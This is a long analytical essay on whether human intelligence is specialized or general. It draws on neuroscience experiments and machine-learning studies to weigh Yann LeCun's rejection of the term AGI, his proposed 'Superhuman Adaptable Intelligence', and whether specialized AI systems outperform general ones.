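Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that the auditory cortex applied a general ability, detecting signals, to a new input rather than acquiring a new ability. They say this worked because the auditory and visual areas have similar basic circuits, and they doubt that the frontal cortex would have done as well. The ferrets could do slightly more than this description suggests, since they could compare stripes as well as detect lights. Sur and his co-authors favoured a similar explanation, suggesting that the primary sensory areas all perform certain standard operations on whatever input they receive.

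The ferrets show that seeing does not require a piece of cortex built only for vision. This does not refute LeCun's argument, because the surgery rerouted the visual input without scrambling it. The retinal fibres formed an orderly map in their new target, so signals from neighbouring points still arrived together, and the auditory cortex could process them with its own local connections.

Even unscrambled images can harm the development of vision if they come at the wrong time. In *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, Griswold and Van Hooser studied ferrets whose eyes had opened too early. Neurons in the ferrets' visual cortex responded to an unusually wide range of speeds and were too active when something moved slowly. Normal development seems to depend on the timing of visual input as well as the kind.

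### Touch and language in blind people's visual cortex

People who grow up blind provide evidence about human brains without surgery. Some read Braille at 7.5 characters a second, and brain scans have shown activity in their primary visual cortex as they read. To test whether the activity mattered, researchers used magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt the cortex under the skull. In one experiment, pulses at the back of the head doubled the errors in Braille reading. In another, they made it harder for blind people to process word meanings. Many neuroscientists concluded that the visual cortex, without input from the eyes, had come to process touch and language.

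Makin and Krakauer dispute this conclusion and think such takeovers never happen. The pulses can affect areas well beyond their target, and in the Braille experiment, pulses over the visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that handles touch from the reading hand. That would be odd if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. Later studies found most of the activity in higher visual areas, some of which respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. These areas also seem to respond to the same kinds of things in blind people as in sighted people. For example, one area that responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people responds in blind people to body parts they feel with their hands.

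Their most striking evidence comes from children born with dense cataracts. Some were as old as 12 when surgeons removed the cataracts, yet they could see something at once and even fell for some of the usual optical illusions. If touch and language had fully taken over the visual cortex, little of it should have been left for vision.

Makin and Krakauer conclude that experience strengthens existing connections and never gives a brain area an entirely new function. Their evidence that this never happens is weaker than the rest of their case. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, recorded from 132 neurons in three ferrets that had lost much of their hearing when young. Touch activated 72% of the neurons, compared with 1% in ferrets with normal hearing. Dormant connections might explain the increase, and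 nobody showed that the ferrets used these responses. But hearing loss had changed what most of the neurons responded to, in a primary area that Makin and Krakauer expected to change little.

This argument is about what areas of the brain can do, whereas LeCun's is about what people can do. Someone who reads Braille quickly has learned a skill that no ancestor had, whichever part of the cortex they use to read it.

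### Where reading settles

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people could not read until a few centuries ago, so evolution has had too little time to produce a brain area for it. Yet practised readers of both alphabets and Chinese characters recognize written words with nearly the same small patch of cortex. Neuroscientists call this patch the visual word form area, and it is on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back. Makin and Krakauer cite an experiment in which sighted people learned Braille and then activated this area when they read by touch.

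Reading uses much the same part of the cortex in different people, whereas its location might be expected to vary if every part could learn anything equally well. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains this consistency as "neuronal recycling", in which reading takes over cortex that already recognizes small shapes in fine detail and has good connections to the language areas. Writing has probably adapted to the brain as well. Letters in many scripts consist of strokes that meet in the same ways as the edges of objects in natural scenes, so scribes, like chess players, may have kept what people found easy.

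Spoken language shows a similar mix of flexibility and constraint. When a stroke around birth damages the left hemisphere, where most people mainly process language, some children still learn to speak normally. They use the matching areas on the right, which in most healthy people are also active during language tasks, but less than those on the left. Many other children with such strokes have lifelong disabilities, so even a newborn's brain cannot move every function to undamaged tissue.

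Reading, like linear algebra and driving, is hard to count among the tasks that people evolved to perform. Biology largely determines where in the brain reading takes place, and perhaps what letters look like, but billions of people have still learned to read.

### A video game without familiar cues

What people have already learned also affects how quickly they pick up something new. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and opens a door. They told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but did not explain the goal. The researchers then changed how the game looked or how its controls worked, while keeping the layout, goal and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

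| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the key, door, spikes and enemies | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Patterns in the empty space disguised ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
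| Disguised ladders and platforms, no two of them alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid which spots held objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the visual cues hidden, players wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Because of these dropouts, the average of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and shuffled controls, which they could hardly finish themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

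To check whether the altered games were simply harder for any player, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller game to an AI agent that learned by trial and error, starting with no knowledge of ladders or keys. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to the agent's performance. But it needed about twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which has its own inductive bias because it is built to treat things that look the same as the same.

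The players' expectations cannot all be inherited. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, and many players had presumably played similar games before. Other expectations appear very early. Two-month-old babies already treat objects as connected wholes, and at three to five months they group things that look alike. They don't learn to recognize particular objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues note that the expectations babies acquire first were also the ones whose removal hurt players' performance most. This suggests that the most useful expectations may be innate, but does not prove it, because a two-month-old has already spent two months looking at objects.

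An expectation that helps with most games can also mislead. In another small game, the players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much. The no free lunch theorem implies that any such bias must hurt performance on some problems.

People without their usual cues took about eleven times as long but could still finish, which matters for the argument about specialization. In a simpler game, people finished in just under a minute, which the researchers counted as about 3,000 action inputs. At that rate, the 20 minutes people took without the cues would be roughly 60,000 inputs, whereas the agent needed about 4 million to finish the simpler game. The players still had some help, since things fell downwards, the arrow keys worked as usual and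 everyone knew that games have goals. The result fits a learner that relies heavily on its expectations and learns slowly without them.

### Machines that learn from scrambled pixels

Programmers can run LeCun's experiment on a neural network by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) did this with a convolutional network. After training on ordinary photographs, the network tended to complete broken shapes, as people do when they see a triangle in a few fragments. After training on shuffled photographs it did not, because its local connections prevented it from finding the structure, as LeCun predicted for the visual cortex.

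Transformers have much less built-in locality, but most of those designed for images first cut the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treat each square as a unit. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, shuffled the pixels before this step. Moving 40% of them reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories, from 82.8% to 80.5%. Moving nearly all of them reduced it sharply, to 57.6%, which is still far above the 0.1% that guessing would achieve.

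The same researchers, some of whom worked at Meta's AI laboratory while LeCun was the company's chief AI scientist, then removed the squares. Their transformer treated every pixel as a separate unit and had to learn from scratch what each position meant. LeCun's device would make no difference to this network, which starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. The network sorted small photographs into 100 categories with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for a network of the same size that used two-by-two-pixel squares. It still has one useful bias, since it applies the same calculations to every pixel. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that shuffling hurts the usual design so badly partly because it disrupts this sharing of calculations.

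This kind of flexibility takes a lot of computation. A standard photograph has 50,176 pixels but only 196 squares, and a transformer compares every unit with every other, so using pixels requires about 65,000 times as many comparisons. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) handled full-size photographs with a design whose computation grows more slowly with the number of units. Accuracy rose from 82.6% with the usual squares to 84.6% with single pixels, though squares of eight by eight already gave 83.9%. The design reads the pixels in sequence, so scrambling them might well affect it. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) has since examined a related question, how well networks learn from predicting raw pixels one at a time as the networks grow.

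A program can also work out the original layout directly. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so their values tend to rise and fall together from one image to the next. The program can use these correlations to put each pixel back near its old neighbours. *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* reported that about a thousand images were enough to find the rough positions of about a thousand pixels.

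Rahman and Nemenman (2023), in *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, needed even fewer images. They shuffled the pixels in artificial 2,500-pixel images of overlapping discs. From 157 images, their program recovered a layout in which the distances between pixels had a correlation above 0.9 with the true distances. A layout learned from the discs also restored photographs of faces, animals and landscapes. The method also showed that the data were two-dimensional, though it could not determine which way up the picture should be. *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) has since restored scrambled images of handwritten digits, and also handled a harder case in which the pixels were split into separate bits and the bits were shuffled.

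These results make the scrambled nerve a better example for LeCun than his count of Boolean functions, because scrambled vision has a pattern. It is ordinary vision plus a list of where each fibre belongs. For a million fibres, the list would take about 18.5 million bits, less than a hundred-millionth of the storage that LeCun allowed the brain. Existing programs can learn smaller versions of the task from modest amounts of data. If the visual cortex could not, its wiring would be preventing it from learning something that other systems can learn.

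The cortex would probably do badly. The brain does use correlations too. Before birth, waves of activity sweep across the retina and make neighbouring cells fire together, which helps their fibres settle into finer order at the other end. But fibres can shift only a short distance, and the device would send most neighbours much too far apart. A person with a computer would have a better chance. Rahman and Nemenman, for example, worked out how to unscramble pictures.

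### Modules, one learner, or a learner with strong biases

Some scientists think the mind consists largely of separate modules, each of which evolved for one job, such as seeing or understanding speech. If they were right, human intelligence would be specialized in the sense LeCun intends, and people would be good at those jobs and poor at others. The cataract patients and the fixed position of reading in the brain fit this view quite well. The ferrets fit it only if the modules are loose enough for one built for sound to work with pictures. Modules that evolved for ancient jobs also don't explain why children can learn to read at all.

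Others think the cortex is a single broad learner that acquires nearly all its abilities from experience. On this view, a brain is specialized only in what it happens to have learned, and a different upbringing would give it different specialities. A defender of this view could say that reading uses the same part of the cortex in everyone because vision and language enter the cortex at the same points and short connections are efficient. That is plausible, but it means that the brain's layout limits how it can learn. The view also doesn't easily explain why some babies never fully recover from a stroke, although their brains have the most time to adapt.

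The evidence best fits a brain that can learn many things but is strongly biased toward some of them. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes how such a brain could develop. The cortex begins as a layered sheet with much the same features throughout, then genes and neural activity gradually divide it into areas. Each area can learn a great deal, but its position, connections and developmental timing make some things much easier to learn than others.

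On this reading, humans are specialized to a degree, more in what they learn quickly than in what they can learn at all. LeCun is right that the visual cortex relies on neighbouring points being related and would probably fail if they were not. But neighbouring points are related in almost everything anyone could look at, including printed pages, X-rays and circuit diagrams, so a learner with a strong bias can still learn a very wide range of things. People should do worst where neighbouring points are unrelated, where things that look alike behave differently, or where the obvious goal is the wrong one. Machines can find patterns in some of these problems, and LeCun's description of humans as specialized is most convincing there.

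## Why LeCun rejects the term AGI, and what he proposes instead

LeCun's claim that humans are specialized does not imply a limit on machine intelligence. In the December podcast, he said that machines will certainly match humans in all domains, but gradually. He thought something near human level, or perhaps only dog level, could arrive in five to ten years at best, and that it might take twenty or more. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), his conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. He objects only to one word, saying "it's the word general that I just don't agree with".

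### What LeCun expects, and when

Some reports of the December exchange wrongly presented it as a dispute over whether human-level AI is possible. Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash* said the two men disagreed on whether machines can ever match human-level intelligence. Mahavadi's *AGI Debate Heats Up as Hassabis, LeCun Clash and Musk Weigh In* said they disagreed on whether AGI is "even possible". Crypto India Magazine also credited Musk with the view that human-level AI is a matter of when, not if. LeCun would agree with that view, but Musk's three-word post did not express it.

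LeCun blurs his objection to the term AGI by calling three different things "complete BS". On the podcast he was describing the concept of general intelligence. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he used the phrase for the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence. In the conversation with Manyika, he used it for small companies that claim they will build AGI in secret within a few years. Only the podcast remark concerns the word "general", so someone could accept his views on LLMs and secretive companies and still use the term AGI.

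LeCun and Hassabis disagreed less about dates than their tone suggested. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January, Hassabis put human-level AGI five to ten years away, which was also LeCun's best case. In February, LeCun was still telling a summit in New Delhi that it was years away, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that by May, Hassabis had become more optimistic and thought AGI possible within five years.

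Legg had already said in mid-December that "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028, according to The Decoder. He meant agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, whereas Hassabis, at Davos, required AGI to handle all of them. AGI forecasts are hard to compare when forecasters define the term differently, and this is one of the better reasons to dislike it.

Most of LeCun's pessimism is about LLMs. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report on an interview clip, gives his arithmetic. A typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word), nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both figures to 100 terabytes and concludes that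 training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The comparison shows that children have an enormous source of data besides language. But it is a poor guide to what intelligence requires, because children born blind receive none of those 115 terabytes and still learn to talk and reason. Bytes are also a crude measure of what there is to learn, since most of what the eye sends in one second repeats the second before. The leading models have also trained on images for years, so "text alone" no longer describes them. In any case, LeCun is arguing here about how to build human-level AI, which has no bearing on whether human intelligence is general.

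### The case against the definitions

In their February paper, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv extend LeCun's objection to the term AGI into a case against its definitions. (Ravid Shwartz-Ziv also co-hosts the podcast on which LeCun made his December remarks.) The authors sort the definitions by whether they concern what a system can do or what it can learn, and by the range of tasks, which might be everything computable, everything humans do, or only work with economic value.

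They then apply three tests. A definition should be feasible, meaning that such a system could exist; consistent, in particular with its own claim to generality; and assessable, meaning that someone could check whether a system meets it. They find no existing definition that passes all three.

Some definitions of AGI cover every computable task, but no finite system could do all of them. Others cover only human abilities, which is feasible, but these definitions "aren't general by definition", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* summarizes the objection.

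OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Decoder lists this among the definitions that the authors consider either impossible to measure or internally inconsistent. The paper's own table includes the wording twice, attributed to different authors and with a different failure each time. Both complaints have some merit. Nobody has an agreed list of economically valuable work, and a system could meet the definition while being useless at everything people do unpaid, which would make it hard to call general. But the two different verdicts on the same wording suggest that the tests depend heavily on the judgement of whoever applies them.

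The other two prominent definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues criticize are more detailed. Morris and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, grade systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults and by whether their abilities are narrow or general. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it with a battery of tests based on a psychological theory of human abilities. Both definitions measure AI against humans, so Goldfeder and colleagues' reasoning implies that they describe human-level AI and mislabel it as AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues also object to any checklist of abilities. The number of possible skills has no limit, so testing them one by one is "a Sisyphean endeavor", and a fixed list doesn't measure how quickly a system could learn a skill that isn't on it.

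That last point is not quite fair to Morris and colleagues, who count learning new skills among the things a general system does, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes. The survey also describes a criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that seems fairer. They say Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general, with nothing in between, and they propose five levels of generality instead. Like Chollet's idea of generality as a spectrum, this greatly weakens the charge of inconsistency.

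However, the definitions conflict with one another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under only one of five families of definition, those based on performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or learning efficiency, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without data on how much human labour AI had replaced. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. Even so, the conflict between definitions is a stronger argument against the term than anything about the human brain, because it would apply even if humans were perfectly general.

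LeCun's case against definitions of AGI based on the human range of abilities is only an objection to the label. He can't call them infeasible, since he expects machines to match humans in all domains. Human-range ability is hard to assess fully, but so is every broad ability, including the one he proposes instead. A commenter in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an older forum thread about his MIT slides, called the reasonable version of his position "a purely terminological complaint" and added that it was not a crazy one.

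### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. It doesn't have to be good at all of these tasks at once. They measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills and learns new tasks.

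They argue that SAI meets the criteria that AGI fails. It is feasible because it covers only useful tasks and requires a system to be able to learn them, not to have mastered them already. It is consistent because they do not claim that it is general. It is assessable because people can measure how long a system takes to learn.

The authors say their definition is closest to Chollet's idea of skill-acquisition efficiency, but they reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. Yet the first half of their own definition, like the word "superhuman", relies on a comparison with humans, since nobody could tell whether a system exceeds humans at a task without knowing how well humans do it.

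The definition depends heavily on utility, which the paper acknowledges it does not define. The paper mentions economic value and agreement across society as candidates and says the choice hardly affects its argument, but the choice considerably affects the definition. The abstract requires SAI to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do", while the formal definition says "any task". If only important tasks count, a company and a public health agency could disagree about whether the same system qualifies. If utility means economic value, SAI has the same problem as OpenAI's definition, because someone has to decide which work is valuable.

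Which of two systems learns faster can depend on how their learning times are averaged. Suppose system A can learn to translate a new language in an hour but needs a year to learn surgery, while system B takes a week to learn each. B has the shorter arithmetic mean, 168 hours against about 4,380, but the slowest task dominates this kind of average. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, puts A ahead, at about 94 hours against 168. The authors don't say how to combine times across tasks, or how fast a system has to learn to qualify as SAI.

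Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify in their metric what else to hold constant. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on Chollet's puzzle tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost-efficiency. A system that learns quickly on a vast number of chips might therefore look far worse if researchers counted money or energy. Goldfeder and colleagues do mention efficiency "under realistic resource constraints" in their discussion, which would help if they specified the constraints.

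A bigger gap in the SAI metric, as stated, is that it doesn't correct for prior knowledge. A system that already knows a task needs no time to learn it, so a system with a huge store of memorized skills would look highly adaptable if judged on speed alone. Chollet's measure corrects for this.

LeCun doesn't want to reward stored knowledge. In May 2026 he quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." According to The Decoder, he was arguing that current LLMs are not intelligent, because real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training. This idea is close to SAI, but the SAI metric is how long a system takes to learn, while the May remark concerns what it can do before it has learned anything about the problem.

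LeCun's May remark also undercuts one of his arguments. He told Manyika that if humans had general intelligence, "you wouldn't be able to buy a $30 gadget that beats you at chess". But by that remark's standard, a gadget that can only play chess has no intelligence.

### A new name for the same goal?

SAI is at least as demanding as the definitions it is meant to replace, except that it allows time to learn.

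| Definition | What the system must do | Which tasks | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Perform | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Perform, and learn new skills | A wide range of non-physical tasks | As well as a typical skilled adult |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Perform | The mental abilities of a well-educated adult | As well as that adult |
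| Goldfeder and colleagues, SAI | Be able to learn | Any human task, and useful tasks beyond | Better than humans |

Allowing for learning does make a difference. A system that knew no medicine but could become a better doctor than any human in a month would count towards SAI, even though it would fail a test of medical knowledge today. But many people already use "AGI" for a system that can learn whatever humans can, so they would not need a new term for it. A machine that met the SAI definition would satisfy nearly all of them and go well beyond what most of them ask for.

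The proposal could also describe something quite unlike AGI, depending on whether a single system adapts or the laboratory that builds the systems does. In *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a review in Machine Learning Times, former Columbia professor Eric Siegel reads the paper as a call to return to narrow AI, with developers tackling one task at a time. That reading fits the paper's slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry, but it fits the paper's definition less well, because a program that only folds proteins cannot adapt to the tasks humans do. A laboratory that trains a separate program for each job is adaptable, though its programs are not. A single system that can learn all the jobs has the breadth that other people call general, even if it hands each job to a specialized part of itself.

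The authors do have views on how to build SAI. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting hidden or future parts of it, along with world models. They are against relying on LLMs that write one token at a time, because they think the errors pile up. LeCun's version of this argument uses a short formula. If each token has a chance $e$ of going wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

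$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. LLMs routinely break both assumptions by noticing and correcting mistakes as they work through long problems. The paper says that SAI doesn't require any particular architecture, so the goal would still stand if the paper were wrong about LLMs.

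Siegel thought the paper was a net positive. He praised "adaptable" as the best word in the name because it refers to something measurable, but he worried that "superhuman" and "intelligence" sustain the old hype. He also pointed out that the new term lets LeCun avoid the incoherence of AGI while keeping enough appeal to attract investors, and that LeCun's company had just raised $1 billion. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is not false because its author profits from it, but that the author's financial interest bears on whether it should serve as a public standard. This applies to both OpenAI's definition of AGI and SAI.

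LeCun doesn't use the new name consistently. In the conversation with Manyika, also published in 2026, he said he preferred "artificial super intelligence" for advanced AI because using it requires no assumptions about human intelligence. That is a fourth alternative to AGI, after human-level AI, advanced machine intelligence and SAI, and the four don't all mean the same thing. He told Manyika that advanced machine intelligence need not be human-level, since animals have it too.

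### Defenders of the term

Some researchers accept the term AGI and think it already applies to existing AI. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that generality had "already been achieved". They compared the LLMs of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was far slower than any modern computer, but users could program it for many different jobs, unlike its predecessors. The comparison is useful against LeCun's argument because engineers have called computers "general-purpose" for decades without implying that they can solve every problem efficiently.

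Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a fuller case in *Nature* in February 2026. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they say general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, humanlike thinking or superhuman ability. No individual human has all of these, so it would be unfair to demand them of a machine.

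Chen and colleagues then set out three levels of evidence. The lowest is the conversation and basic literacy that Turing's imitation game tests. The next is expert performance, including gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. They judged that the leading LLMs had reached the first two levels, and concluded that if individual people have general intelligence, so do these models.

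Chen and colleagues acknowledge the view, which LeCun holds, that general intelligence does not exist, even in humans. In a passage quoted in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they call this view coherent and philosophically interesting, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That is a fair description of how people use the term, but it doesn't refute the view. They also accept some of the same evidence as LeCun. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, which no human could do. Chen and colleagues conclude that general intelligence doesn't require universal ability, while LeCun concludes from human weaknesses of the same kind that humans aren't general.

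A deeper disagreement is about learning speed. Children learn concepts from far fewer examples than LLMs need, and critics often cite this as a reason to deny that LLMs are intelligent. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a single year. By the SAI metric, the one-year player is ten times as adaptable. Both claims can be true, since the first is about the skill and the second is about how the player acquired it, but they lead to different verdicts on a system that knows a lot and learns slowly. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, took a position between the two in May. He said he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still could not learn from experience.

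Philosophers found other weak points in the *Nature* piece. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet accuse people of bias towards humans for saying that intelligence requires a body. Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without being intelligent. Kenny Easwaran doubted that Turing would have assumed, as Chen and colleagues do, that humans have general intelligence. He wrote that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other, but usually much more slowly, which could make it much less intelligent. LeCun had made nearly the same point to Hassabis. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the *Nature* piece for treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as interchangeable.

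The dispute resumed in July 2026, when Andrew Gordon Wilson claimed that AI had passed a common-sense standard for AGI. LeCun replied, "The G in AGI is nonsense". Wilson is a machine-learning researcher at New York University, where LeCun also teaches, and co-wrote the papers on the no free lunch theorem and epiplexity with Goldblum, Finzi and others.

Wilson could accept that and keep his claim by calling the standard something else. Whether AI has reached that standard doesn't depend on whether "general" is the right adjective for it. Words also often outlive their literal meaning. Physicists kept using "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they had learned to split atoms. LeCun thinks AI hasn't reached human level because, he says, LLMs cannot cope with what they were never trained on. People can test that claim about LLMs whatever they call the goal.

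## Whether specialized AI systems beat general ones

Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. This is engineering advice, and although they treat it as part of the same argument as their claim about humans, either claim could be true without the other. Even if people could learn any job equally well, it might still be worthwhile to build a separate machine for each one, just as it is worthwhile for people to train as either surgeons or pilots. And even if evolution has left human brains specialized, a company might still do best to train one machine on everything, because the machine can use far more kinds of data than any animal has encountered. The evidence below is about how to build AI and does not show how general human intelligence is.

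### Why the authors favour specialists

Their main reason is that resources are finite. They point out that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the best combination for any one of them. Similarly, they expect an AI system that concentrates on one task to improve at it more than a system that also covers unrelated ones.

A lot depends on whether the fields are really "unrelated". Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model to work in 1,000 fields. If the fields have nothing in common, each gets $1 million of training, and a specialist with a budget of $10 million should win. But if half of the training goes on skills that every field needs, such as reading, writing code and checking an argument, then each field benefits from more than $500 million, and the specialist would probably lose. General models also have far more paying customers, so in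 practice the two kinds of system rarely have equal resources.

A second reason is that tasks can interfere with one another. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. If one task requires a higher value for a number and another requires a lower one, training can produce a compromise that suits neither. Researchers call this negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can also help when the tasks share a structure, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which effect is stronger.

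They also argue that planning is intractable in the worst case, and that an agent can avoid the worst cases by restricting itself to a narrow range of problems. LeCun and Manyika discuss a famous early example, the General Problem Solver of the 1950s. Its creators thought it could solve any problem whose solutions it could search for and check, but for most interesting problems the search takes far too long. This is a good argument against using one search method for everything, but a weaker one against a general learner, which could also recognize when a problem has an easy structure and use it.

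Many large AI models already have specialized parts, which the authors see as an acknowledgement of these limits. In a "mixture of experts", a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. But engineers adopted this design largely to save computation, since it lets them enlarge a model without using all of it on every token. The experts don't necessarily specialize by subject, either. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that processed it.

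### AlphaFold

The paper's best example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind designed the neural network for this one job and trained it on the roughly 170,000 protein structures laboratories had determined. In a blind test in 2020, it predicted the structures of many proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory methods. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for it. LeCun told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he hopes for more generic ones.

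AlphaFold shows how much a specialized system can achieve, but it did not beat a general one. The other entrants in 2020 were also programs built to predict protein structures, and no general model of the time could attempt the task. The next major version, AlphaFold 3, came out in 2024 and also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Although it is still specialized in molecules, this broader system was more accurate than many tools built for just one of those jobs.

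### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. Many people take the essay as support for large general models, so it can be read as an argument against specialization.

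Goldfeder and colleagues say they agree with Sutton, because knowing a lot about a domain is different from concentrating on it. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

The distinction between general learning methods and specialized systems is sound. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, the kind of learning Sutton recommends, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. AlphaFold 3 is also specialized, yet it has less knowledge of protein geometry built into its design than AlphaFold 2.

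Although specialization is compatible with the bitter lesson, it isn't necessarily the better way to use computing power, because a specialized system can run out of data. AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed, but laboratories take months or years to determine some protein structures. When a field has little data of its own, scaling up may require learning from other fields too.

### Olympiads in mathematics and programming

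The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialized systems solved four of the 2024 problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

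A year later, DeepMind entered a version of Gemini, its general model, with a reasoning mode called Deep Think. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points. It worked from the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit.

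This was only a qualified win for generality, because both sides mixed general and specialized elements. DeepMind had given this version of Gemini extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and hints on how to approach IMO questions. The specialized systems also had general parts. AlphaProof was built around a pre-trained language model, and a fine-tuned Gemini had translated about a million problems into formal language for its training. The two results also came from different problems a year apart, and AI improves a lot in a year.

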